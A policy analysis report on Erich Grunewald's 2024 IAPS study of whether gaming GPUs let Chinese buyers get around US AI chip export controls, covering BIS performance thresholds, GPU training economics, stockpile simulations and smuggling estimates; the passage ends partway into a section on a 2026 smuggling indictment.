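# Consumer Gaming GPUs and US AI Chip Export Controls: Erich Grunewald's 2024 Analysis

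## What the export rules cover and what the report asks

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. The controls mainly cover GPUs built for data centers and largely exempt those in graphics cards for gaming PCs. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked whether China could use gaming cards to get around the controls. He concluded that a determined buyer could gather enough of them to build significant AI capabilities, but not enough to keep up with the most advanced AI development. He advised the US government to watch the exemption and narrow it, but not to end it immediately.

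Nvidia, an American chip designer, makes both consumer GPUs (also called gaming GPUs), such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and data center GPUs, such as the H100.

### Why AI takes so many chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output fits the training data. The work is almost all multiplication and addition, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimates in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that training a model in the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, takes around 10²⁵ FLOP. An RTX 4090 can in theory perform about 330 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running at that rate without a pause, one card would take roughly 960 years to train such a model.

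Developers cut the training time of large models to months by dividing the work among thousands of chips. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the data and must keep exchanging results with the others, so the links between chips (the interconnect) matter as well as raw speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its own memory, also matters. Whoever controls the supply of fast chips therefore has some influence over who can train large models, and US export policy tries to use that influence.

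### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued its original AI chip rule on October 7, 2022. BIS said it feared China would use advanced chips to train models for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The rule did not cover gaming cards, which lack such links, or the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made with slower links for the Chinese market.

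A year later BIS dropped the condition on links after learning, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that certain other chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it already controlled. Under the new rule, speed alone can bring a chip under control. A separate test of performance density (speed divided by chip area) stops buyers from combining a larger number of small data center chips instead. BIS also extended the license requirement to many countries through which chips might reach China. It reviewed license applications for China itself under a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal was the default.

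The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each one as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different precisions on a common scale. If the results still differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

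Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to about 661. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 5,285, and the 16-bit figure gives the same result (330.3 × 16). The threshold is 4,800, so the card exceeds it by 10%, the same margin that 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* gives. A modest cut in speed would have put the card below the threshold, and Nvidia soon made that cut in a version for China.

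### The data center distinction

By speed alone, then, the 2023 rule would have treated the RTX 4090 like an H100. BIS avoided this by asking a further question, whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for use in data centers. The answer decides which of these rules applies to an export to China:

| Designed or marketed for data centers? | Performance | Rule for China |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more | Individual license |
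| Yes | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | License Exception, after notice to BIS |
| No | TPP of 4,800 or more | License Exception, after notice to BIS |
| No | TPP below 4,800 | Outside this control |

The last row matters most to ordinary gamers. Without it, a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 would need a license if its die measured 270 square millimeters or less, and as chips improved, the control would cover more mid-range gaming GPUs. BIS said it added the carve-out to keep the new thresholds from catching a growing number of chips unrelated to data centers.

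The distinction between gaming and data center GPUs depends on a product's purpose and marketing, both of which a buyer can ignore. The French competition authority is also questioning whether the two are separate product categories. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia warned investors that the inquiry may affect how the export controls apply to gaming products sold in France and elsewhere in Europe.

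### What the License Exception requires

A License Exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without an individual license if it meets set conditions. The exception for fast gaming chips is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), and its terms are in section 740.8 of BIS's export regulations, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. The exporter needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. It must notify BIS through the agency's online system at least 25 calendar days before shipping to China. The notice must include the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document that shows how the company designed and marketed the chip. A single notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same customer, up to the quantity and value listed in the notice.

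BIS then reviews the notice with other export control agencies. Within the 25 days, it either lets the shipment go ahead, with a confirmation number for the customs filing, or tells the exporter to apply for a license. Section 740.8 lists no grounds for refusal and sets no test that BIS must apply, so the exception is at the agency's discretion and exporters cannot count on it in advance.

An exporter may not use the NAC exception for a transaction that needs a license under part 744 or part 746 of the regulations. Part 744 covers military end uses and listed entities, which are organizations that the US government has named as subject to extra restrictions. Part 746 covers embargoes and sanctions. Exporters can, at least formally, use the exception for sales to anyone else in China. Grunewald uses "exemption" to mean both this exception and the unrestricted sale of cards below 4,800.

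### The rules in late 2026

Washington has changed its AI chip policy several times since 2024, but this structure remains in place. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for data center chips that kept China in the lowest of three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. The replacement's scope and timing were still uncertain when Nvidia filed its report in August 2026. A recent table of contents of *15 CFR Part 740*, which contains the license exceptions, still lists section 740.8 under its old title.

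A less visible change may matter more for gaming cards. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needs a license to send China the H20, a data center chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, or any other chip that achieves the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia described the requirement without giving figures or mentioning an exception for gaming products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China* suggested that the tighter limits had also hit the RTX 5090D, a gaming card that Nvidia had already slowed for the Chinese market, though Nvidia had made no statement. Such notices to individual companies usually rest on part 744. If this one does, NAC is not available for anything it covers.

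In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it decides these applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of US shipments, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export. The rule amends parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations but does not change NAC.

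None of these rules names the RTX 5090, but the TPP threshold of 2023 keeps the card out of mainland China. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second at 4 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is 1,676, which gives a TPP of about 6,700, some 40% above the limit. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* also attributes the card's absence to the performance thresholds, although it counts power draw among them and the BIS rule contains no such limit. "Banned" is legally too strong, because the card could be exported with either a license or clearance under NAC. It has neither, so it has no official release in China. It is hard to tell from outside whether Nvidia gave notice and was refused or never tried, because BIS must by statute keep most licensing information confidential.

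The RTX 5090's specifications, including a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, would now qualify it for case-by-case review. But BIS wrote that policy with data center chips such as Nvidia's H200 in mind, and it applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia stores and distributes a substantial portion of its products from Hong Kong, so to qualify, those gaming cards would first have to go through a laboratory in the United States.

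Nvidia still ships slower cards to China. In August 2026 it described itself as shut out of the country's data center market but able to ship "uncontrolled products", including gaming and workstation GPUs. It also expects the controls to become more restrictive as gaming GPUs improve. The threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2023, while the top gaming card has gone from 5,285 to about 6,700, and cheaper models will presumably exceed the threshold too.

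### What the report rests on

Grunewald uses several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. For current activity, the IAPS report relies on news stories about Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards for AI work and about resellers who stockpile them. Such stories can establish that a practice exists, but they are a poor guide to its scale because neither the workshops nor their customers have any reason to publish figures.

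Grunewald reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing, which makes many machines work on one problem, to judge whether gaming GPUs could do the work of data center GPUs. This is a sound way to distinguish fundamental obstacles from those that engineering could overcome, but it produces informed estimates of the performance penalty rather than measurements from a working cluster of several hundred thousand gaming cards.

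The report's projections come from simulations of a hypothetical "stockpiler", meaning Chinese actors who try to acquire as many high-end consumer GPUs as they can. The simulations run through 2035 in three scenarios, which differ in how much the stockpiler spends and how freely it can buy. The results depend on assumptions about budgets, prices and market access, and they cannot show whether anyone in China wants to stockpile GPUs. Grunewald treats that as a separate question, which depends mostly on how good China's own AI chips become.

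The IAPS report makes four key points. There is evidence that Chinese actors already use American-designed consumer GPUs for AI, probably for small and moderate-size jobs. Under 2024 policy and enforcement, they could likely acquire millions of these GPUs within the decade, although the detailed findings give a more cautious estimate of hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. That many GPUs would likely be enough for significant AI capabilities. BIS, other policymakers and the GPU makers could take measures that would reduce the number reaching Chinese actors.

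## How gaming GPUs compare with data center GPUs for AI work

The value of a stockpile of gaming cards depends on how much AI work each card can do. Going by headline specifications, an RTX 4090 has roughly a third of an H100's speed, memory and memory bandwidth, but its links to other GPUs are only a fourteenth as fast. The table also includes the RTX 5090 and the B300, a data center GPU that Nvidia has shipped since January 2026, according to the website TrendFlows.

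| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 330 | 419 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| The same with 32-bit running totals | 165 | 210 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 32 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Links to other GPUs (GB per second, both directions) | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
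| Maximum power (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 | about 1,100 |
| US price | $3,750 with its share of a server (2024) | over $7,000 (October 2026) | $25,000–31,000 (August 2026) | about $70,000–85,000 with its share of a server (November 2026) |

The prices are less certain than the specifications. The RTX 4090 price is one-eighth of the $30,000 that *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives for an eight-card server. The RTX 5090 price comes from TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026). The H100 range comes from *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026), which takes it from third-party pricing guides. The B300 price is inferred from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which reports that sellers in China ask up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price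 of $570,000 to $680,000 for a server that normally has eight GPUs.

### How the differences slow a large model

The second row of the table matters more for training than the first. A chip that multiplies long lists of 16-bit numbers has to keep a running total of the results. Updating a 16-bit total is fast, but rounding errors build up, so developers usually train with 32-bit totals. Data center GPUs can do this at full speed, while the gaming cards drop to half speed. An H100 is therefore six times as fast as an RTX 4090 with 32-bit totals, compared with three times as fast with 16-bit totals.

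Memory limits how much of a model fits on one card. In standard training, each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes up 16 bytes, because the GPU stores the number, its latest correction and the records it needs to calculate the next correction. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB. An RTX 4090 has room for 1.5 billion parameters and a B300 for 18 billion, and that leaves no space for activations, the intermediate results that the chip keeps until it has calculated the corrections. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* that a single text of 16,000 tokens, or word fragments, produces 68 GB of activations in an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama family. Developers can discard the activations and recalculate them when needed. According to Sun and colleagues, this saves 90% of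 that memory but requires a third more computation.

Running a trained model takes less memory than training it, about 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. A 70-billion-parameter model then fills 140 GB, so it needs six RTX 4090s, five RTX 5090s, two H100s or one B300. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast the model runs. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory, so its top speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model of 16 GB, the limit is about 63 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, 112 on an RTX 5090, 209 on an H100 and 500 on a B300. An operator can serve many users with each read of the parameters, but each user's text also takes up memory, and gaming cards soon run out.

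When a model no longer fits on one card, the effect of the links between cards depends on how the developer divides the work. If several cards share each layer, they must exchange results at every layer. If each card instead processes its own share of the data, the cards must combine their corrections after every step. If memory is so short that they also split the parameters among themselves, they must exchange those too. Luo and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this kind of communication took up about 70% of training time on servers with gaming cards.

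Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic. Each card holds a run of consecutive layers and passes only its output to the next card, as on an assembly line. The drawback is idle time, since the last card has nothing to do until the first results reach it and the first card has to wait at the end. In a simple pipeline with p stages that splits its data into m pieces, the idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

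With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the cards are idle 47% of the time. With 56 pieces, this falls to 11%, but each piece in progress needs memory for its activations. Gaming cards are short of the memory that would let them work over slow links.

### Training experiments on gaming cards

Two research teams at Tsinghua University in Beijing have found ways to avoid much of this problem. Sun and colleagues, who included a researcher from the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI, trained Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on 64 RTX 4090s. Their system, MEPipe, cuts each training text into slices and starts working backward through them early, so that a card can release the activations of one slice before it stores many others. It also postpones calculations that other cards don't depend on and does them when a card would otherwise be idle.

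The team compared the cluster with 32 A100s, the generation of data center GPUs before the H100. A training step for the 13-billion-parameter model took 5.9 seconds on the gaming cards and 6.1 seconds on the A100s. For the 34-billion-parameter model, the times were 17.0 and 16.2 seconds. Two gaming cards therefore did about as much work as one A100. An A100 server cost five times as much as a gaming server, so the gaming cluster delivered 2.5 times as much training per dollar.

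Each RTX 4090 averaged 116 trillion operations per second on the 13-billion-parameter model, a utilization (the share of theoretical speed that a real workload achieves) of 35%. However, the team used 32-bit totals, which lower the card's ceiling to 165 trillion. Against that ceiling, utilization was 70%, practically the same as the A100's 71%. At this scale, the software had therefore made up for nearly all of the card's disadvantage in memory and links, leaving mostly its slower arithmetic.

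Luo and colleagues studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on more specialized data, on a single server with eight RTX 4090s. Their program, RoundPipe, keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each group of layers to the next card in line. It ran 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The team also fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model, but used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Main memory use reached about 750 GB, far more than a gaming PC has.

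The eight gaming cards reached at least 76% of the speed of eight A800s running existing software. The A800 is the version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. This comparison favors the gaming cards because only they used the new program, RoundPipe. On the A800s, RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing software.

Both results are speeds over short stretches of training, on clusters that were tiny compared with those of leading AI developers. At 116 trillion operations per second, one RTX 4090 would take about 2,700 years to perform the 10²⁵ operations needed to train a GPT-4-class model, and the 64 cards at Tsinghua would take 43 years. A cluster of 25,000 cards, the number of GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-4, would take only 40 days if every card kept up the same pace, which is doubtful.

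A larger cluster usually divides a training batch of limited size among more pipelines, so each pipeline gets fewer pieces and spends more time idle. Sun and colleagues imitated this effect for clusters of 1,024 and 2,048 cards by giving their 64 cards smaller batches, and MEPipe's lead over other pipeline methods grew. The test did not measure congestion in a network that connects thousands of servers. Larger models also need longer pipelines. The 34-billion-parameter model took 16 stages, twice as many as the 13-billion-parameter one.

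Hardware failures are another problem. The team expected them to take up less than 5% of training time on a thousand RTX 4090s, assuming one failure every 12 hours, as with a thousand A100s, and a few minutes to recover from each. At the same rate per card, a cluster of 25,000 gaming cards would have a failure about every half hour, and three-minute recoveries would take up about a tenth of training time. Gaming cards that run day and night in a server may well fail more often than A100s. These problems don't rule out a large cluster, but a test on 64 cards cannot show how efficient one would be.

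### What the speed costs

The estimates in the IAPS report favor gaming cards on price and data center GPUs on speed. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. In actual training of large models, Grunewald estimated, data center GPUs would be about three times as fast in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Dividing the price ratio by the speed ratio gives the amount of training per dollar:

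10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 times as much for gaming cards in 2025

10 / 5 = 2 times as much in 2035, if the price ratio stays the same

These sums leave out servers, networking and power, and they depend on a price ratio that no longer holds. The RTX 5090 once sold for less than $2,000, but on November 15, 2026, the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) also found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months.

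At $7,000, an RTX 5090 costs 23% to 28% as much as an H100. If the H100 trains three times as fast, the RTX 5090 still provides 1.2 to 1.5 times as much training per dollar. At $2,000, it would have provided 4.2 to 5.2 times as much. But with 32-bit totals, the H100's peak speed is 4.7 times that of the RTX 5090, and if training speeds differed by that much, the H100 would provide more training per dollar.

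Server costs change the ratio only slightly, because both kinds of GPU need servers. Networking and power weaken the case for gaming cards more, since a buyer needs three times as many to do the same work. Sun and colleagues calculated that, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 cluster would take about 24 years to save enough electricity to make up for its higher price. For an H100 and three RTX 5090s at late 2026 prices, the same calculation gives 4 to 11 years, even without counting the cost of cooling.

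SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.17 per hour in July 2026, compared with $0.68 for the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card. As a rough comparison, a gaming card that cost as much per hour as the workstation card but trained at a third of the H100's speed would cost $2.04 to do what an H100 does in an hour. Gaming cards can therefore be cheaper to buy but more expensive over a cluster's lifetime, at least for a buyer who is free to choose either.

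At the $3.4 million that Ferreira reports for an eight-GPU B300 server in China, each B300 costs $425,000, as much as 61 RTX 5090s at the American price. Since the B300's peak speed is 5 to 11 times that of the RTX 5090, depending on how the chips accumulate sums, the gaming cards would provide roughly 6 to 11 times as much arithmetic per dollar. That is an upper limit, because the RTX 5090 has no official release in mainland China either and resellers presumably charge extra for it. If they marked it up as steeply as the B300, the advantage would shrink to what it is in the United States. The appeal of gaming cards to Chinese buyers therefore comes largely from export controls on other chips.

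### A widening gap

IAPS expected data center GPUs to pull further ahead because their performance was improving faster and because GPU makers want companies to buy the more expensive product. The next generation of chips fits this forecast. Peak 16-bit speed rose by 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, but it more than doubled from the H100 to the B300, which also has 3.6 times as much memory. The B300's peak speed is now 5.4 times that of the RTX 5090, already a larger gap than Grunewald forecast for training speeds in 2035. Peak speed is not the same as training speed, but the gaming card's slower memory and links are unlikely to narrow the gap in training.

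The gap may be even wider for running models. Developers increasingly store finished models as 4-bit numbers, and TrendFlows lists the B300 at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion, about an eighth as many.

Grunewald acknowledged that the trend might reverse if gaming cards became the only way for GPU makers to earn money from China's large AI chip market. Nvidia was close to that position in August 2026, when it was shut out of the data center market there but still sold gaming GPUs. However, a gaming card below the TPP threshold of 4,800 can perform fewer than 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than the 2022 RTX 4090. Nvidia could still give such a card more memory or faster links. The threshold does not limit these, but the additional license requirement of April 2025 might.

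### Drivers, card shape and rebuilt cards

IAPS names three obstacles unrelated to speed: the driver software, the cards' physical shape, and limited access to warranty and support, since Nvidia's driver license prohibits the use of many gaming cards in data centers. Grunewald judged that a substantial engineering effort could probably manage all three, leaving "somewhat inferior throughput" as the main disadvantage. The Tsinghua experiments, in which a research group got gaming cards to work together efficiently, support this for small clusters. They don't show whether tens of thousands of cards could be maintained for years without the manufacturer's help.

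The cards' shape is an easier problem to solve, and Chinese workshops are already solving it. A high-end gaming card is a thick block with three fans, designed to sit alone in a roomy PC case. It does not fit in a standard server chassis, and its power connector is often awkwardly placed. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a factory that moves the GPU and memory chips onto a slimmer circuit board with a server-rack cooler and the power connector at the end. Robotic arms and automated soldering equipment do much of the work.

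Other workshops replace the memory chips with higher-capacity ones, according to news reports that IAPS cites, which addresses limited memory, one of the main weaknesses of gaming cards. An RTX 4090 with twice its normal memory could hold twice as much of a model, so a developer could use fewer cards and shorter pipelines. The upgrade does not speed up the card's arithmetic or its links to other GPUs.

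So at least one firm has automated the conversions, but it is unclear from the reports how many of the cards end up in large clusters. TechRadar's only source is a video from the Chinese platform Bilibili, which shows shelves full of RTX 5090s but doesn't support a firm count, despite the "thousands" in the headline. Buyers probably want server-ready cards, since somebody paid for the production line, but the article doesn't name any. A customer could put eight of the cards in a server to fine-tune a model, as the Tsinghua team did, or to run a finished model for paying users, which requires far less communication between servers than training a large model.

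## How many gaming GPUs China could acquire, forecast and observed

In the baseline scenario of the IAPS simulations, the stockpiler imports cards legally but avoids provoking the United States and its allies into stricter controls. Grunewald considered this scenario likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and the US government makes no major changes to its gaming GPU policy or enforcement.

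In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily on legal imports and still has broad access to the market. Grunewald calls this scenario implausible because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and he treats the result as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and must get others through illicit trade. Grunewald gives no likelihood for this scenario in the executive summary.

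In the simulations, China stockpiled hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut the number by "half an order of magnitude", or a factor of about 3.2. A stockpile of 1,000,000 cards would shrink to about 320,000.

Conditions in late 2026 don't match any one scenario. Chinese buyers can still import slower cards legally, as in the baseline, but they have to get the RTX 5090 through unofficial channels. At late 2026 prices, a budget that would once have bought a million RTX 5090s buys fewer than 290,000. The price increase alone therefore shrinks the stockpile about as much as IAPS expected better enforcement to, but only while prices stay high.

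### What a stockpile could train

IAPS concluded that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. The following calculation is an illustration and not part of the IAPS simulations. It uses the formula

training time = total FLOP / (number of cards × peak speed × utilization)

Suppose that the stockpiler has 100,000 RTX 4090s, about as many as would remain of a 300,000-card stockpile under improved enforcement. Each card has a peak speed of 165 trillion operations per second with 32-bit running totals. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but a common outside estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the rounder CSIS figure of 10²⁵. With the higher figure and a utilization of 30%, the training time is

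2.1 × 10²⁵ / (100,000 × 1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30) ≈ 4.2 million seconds ≈ 49 days

The table shows how the answer changes with utilization and with the size of the model's training run.

| Utilization | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 days | 147 days | 701 days |
| 30% | 23 days | 49 days | 234 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 29 days | 140 days |
| 70% | 10 days | 21 days | 100 days |

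The Tsinghua team that built MEPipe reached 70% of the same peak speed, but on only 64 cards. At the team's assumed failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 cards would have a failure about every seven minutes. If each recovery took three minutes, the cluster would lose 30% to 40% of its time, before counting any slowdown from network congestion. A utilization of 30% is therefore a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured it at this scale. Even at 10%, the cluster would train a GPT-4-class model in about five months. The IAPS claim therefore requires the stockpiler to get 100,000 cards to work as one machine, but not at high efficiency. At the 2024 price of $3,750 per card, including its share of a server, the hardware would have cost $375 million.

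But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and leading developers now use far more compute. According to CSIS, the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 defined the frontier as 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the 100,000 cards almost eight months at 30% utilization. CSIS also cites expert estimates in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that training a leading model could require millions of chips by 2030. A million RTX 4090s match the peak speed of about 330,000 H100s, so even a stockpile of that many would fall well short, as Grunewald expected.

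He also forecast that within five years the stockpiler could train a model with as much compute as he expected OpenAI's GPT-5 to use. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but did not disclose its training compute, so outsiders cannot check this forecast exactly. At 30% utilization, 100,000 RTX 4090s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That would be enough to train GPT-5 if it took no more than seven times as much compute as GPT-4.

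### Competition from Chinese-made chips

Grunewald thought demand for such a stockpile would depend mostly on China's own chip industry. If Chinese companies could buy plenty of domestic AI chips with good software, they would have little reason to use gaming cards, except in the short term. He expected domestic chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming GPUs, without the gaming cards' problems of shape and support.

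IAPS estimated that the stockpile would provide at most a fifth as much compute as Chinese-made AI chips. If the chips are equally fast, a stockpile of a million gaming cards would imply at least five million Chinese chips. How much Chinese companies need gaming cards would also depend on how easily they could smuggle data center GPUs or rent computing power from foreign cloud providers.

Chinese chips have since become faster than Grunewald expected. In a 2025 working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the best banned American chip was two to three times as fast for training as the best Chinese one. If they meant a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, the Chinese chip would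 reach roughly 750 to 1,100 trillion, compared with 419 trillion for the RTX 5090.

Chinese developers nevertheless preferred American hardware. By 2025, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist attributed the preference to better performance, larger supply and more mature software. Gaming cards also run Nvidia's software, so they may appeal to smaller developers even when a Chinese chip is faster.

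Supply is harder to judge. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two smaller chips called dies. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 2 to 3 million of these dies for Huawei. If Huawei lost a quarter of its chips in assembly, that was enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs. But Huawei cannot count on getting more dies from TSMC, which came under investigation for making them. Because the dies were made in Taiwan, their number is also a poor guide to how many chips China can produce by itself.

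Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows a rough check on the total. Epoch, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100. Its figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Nvidia's H20 accounted for about 220,000 of them, so Chinese-made chips supplied at most a million, and probably fewer, because China had also legally imported other Nvidia chips before the 2023 rule. A fifth of a million H100-equivalents is the computing power of about 600,000 RTX 4090s. A gaming stockpile would have to be larger than that to exceed the share that IAPS forecast.

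### The return of the H200

None of the three scenarios allowed for looser controls on data center GPUs. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. He argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

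Under the January 2026 rule, exporters could send China at most 890,000 H200s, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 2.7 million RTX 4090s. IAPS calculated that they would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, which must therefore be less than 360,000 H200s' worth of chips (890,000 / 2.5). Epoch's figures imply that China already had more than five times as much by the end of 2025, so the baseline presumably includes only new supply. If so, IAPS expected Chinese factories to add fairly little in 2026, not enough to make every other source of compute unnecessary.

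H200 sales on that scale would remove most of the reason to stockpile gaming cards, but Nvidia was still shut out of China's data center market in August 2026. The H20 had met a similar obstacle in 2025. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of that chip after Washington lifted its own restrictions in July. Chinese companies can lack foreign chips even when the United States is willing to sell them, so their own government's policy on gaming cards could matter as much as BIS's.

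### Estimates of smuggled compute

Before he turned to gaming cards, Grunewald studied the smuggling of data center GPUs in IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*. He found that it was already happening to a limited extent and might grow. It then grew more than he expected. In October 2023, he and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their 2025 paper gives a median estimate of about 140,000 for that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The gaming GPU forecast relies on similar judgments about what determined buyers can obtain, so it could be far off as well.

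Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. It would match the peak speed of about two million RTX 4090s, a stockpile that IAPS thought might take most of a decade to build.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled up the result to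 include undetected smuggling.

Epoch's estimate depends most on its assumption that investigators and reporters had detected about a quarter of all diversion. It based this partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which had found detection rates of 25% and 33%. Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible. With the same evidence, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as 80%. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

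For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Based on press investigations, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that end users bring in the rest. The median was about 700,000. Epoch then combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from them, with more weight on the diversion cases.

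The two methods roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both and the vendor calculation follows the model Grunewald and Fist built for 2024. Their paper therefore only weakly confirms Epoch's result.

Neither estimate measures the trade in gaming cards. The chip models in Epoch AI's lists of cases are all data center GPUs. Grunewald and Fist write of "export-controlled" chips, which could in principle include the RTX 4090, but the press reports they extrapolate from mostly concern H100s. Smuggled gaming cards would add to both totals, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for them.

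### The EarthMade indictment

A criminal case from October 2026 appeared to involve gaming cards. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a federal grand jury charged Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers containing American GPUs to China. The charges have not been proven.

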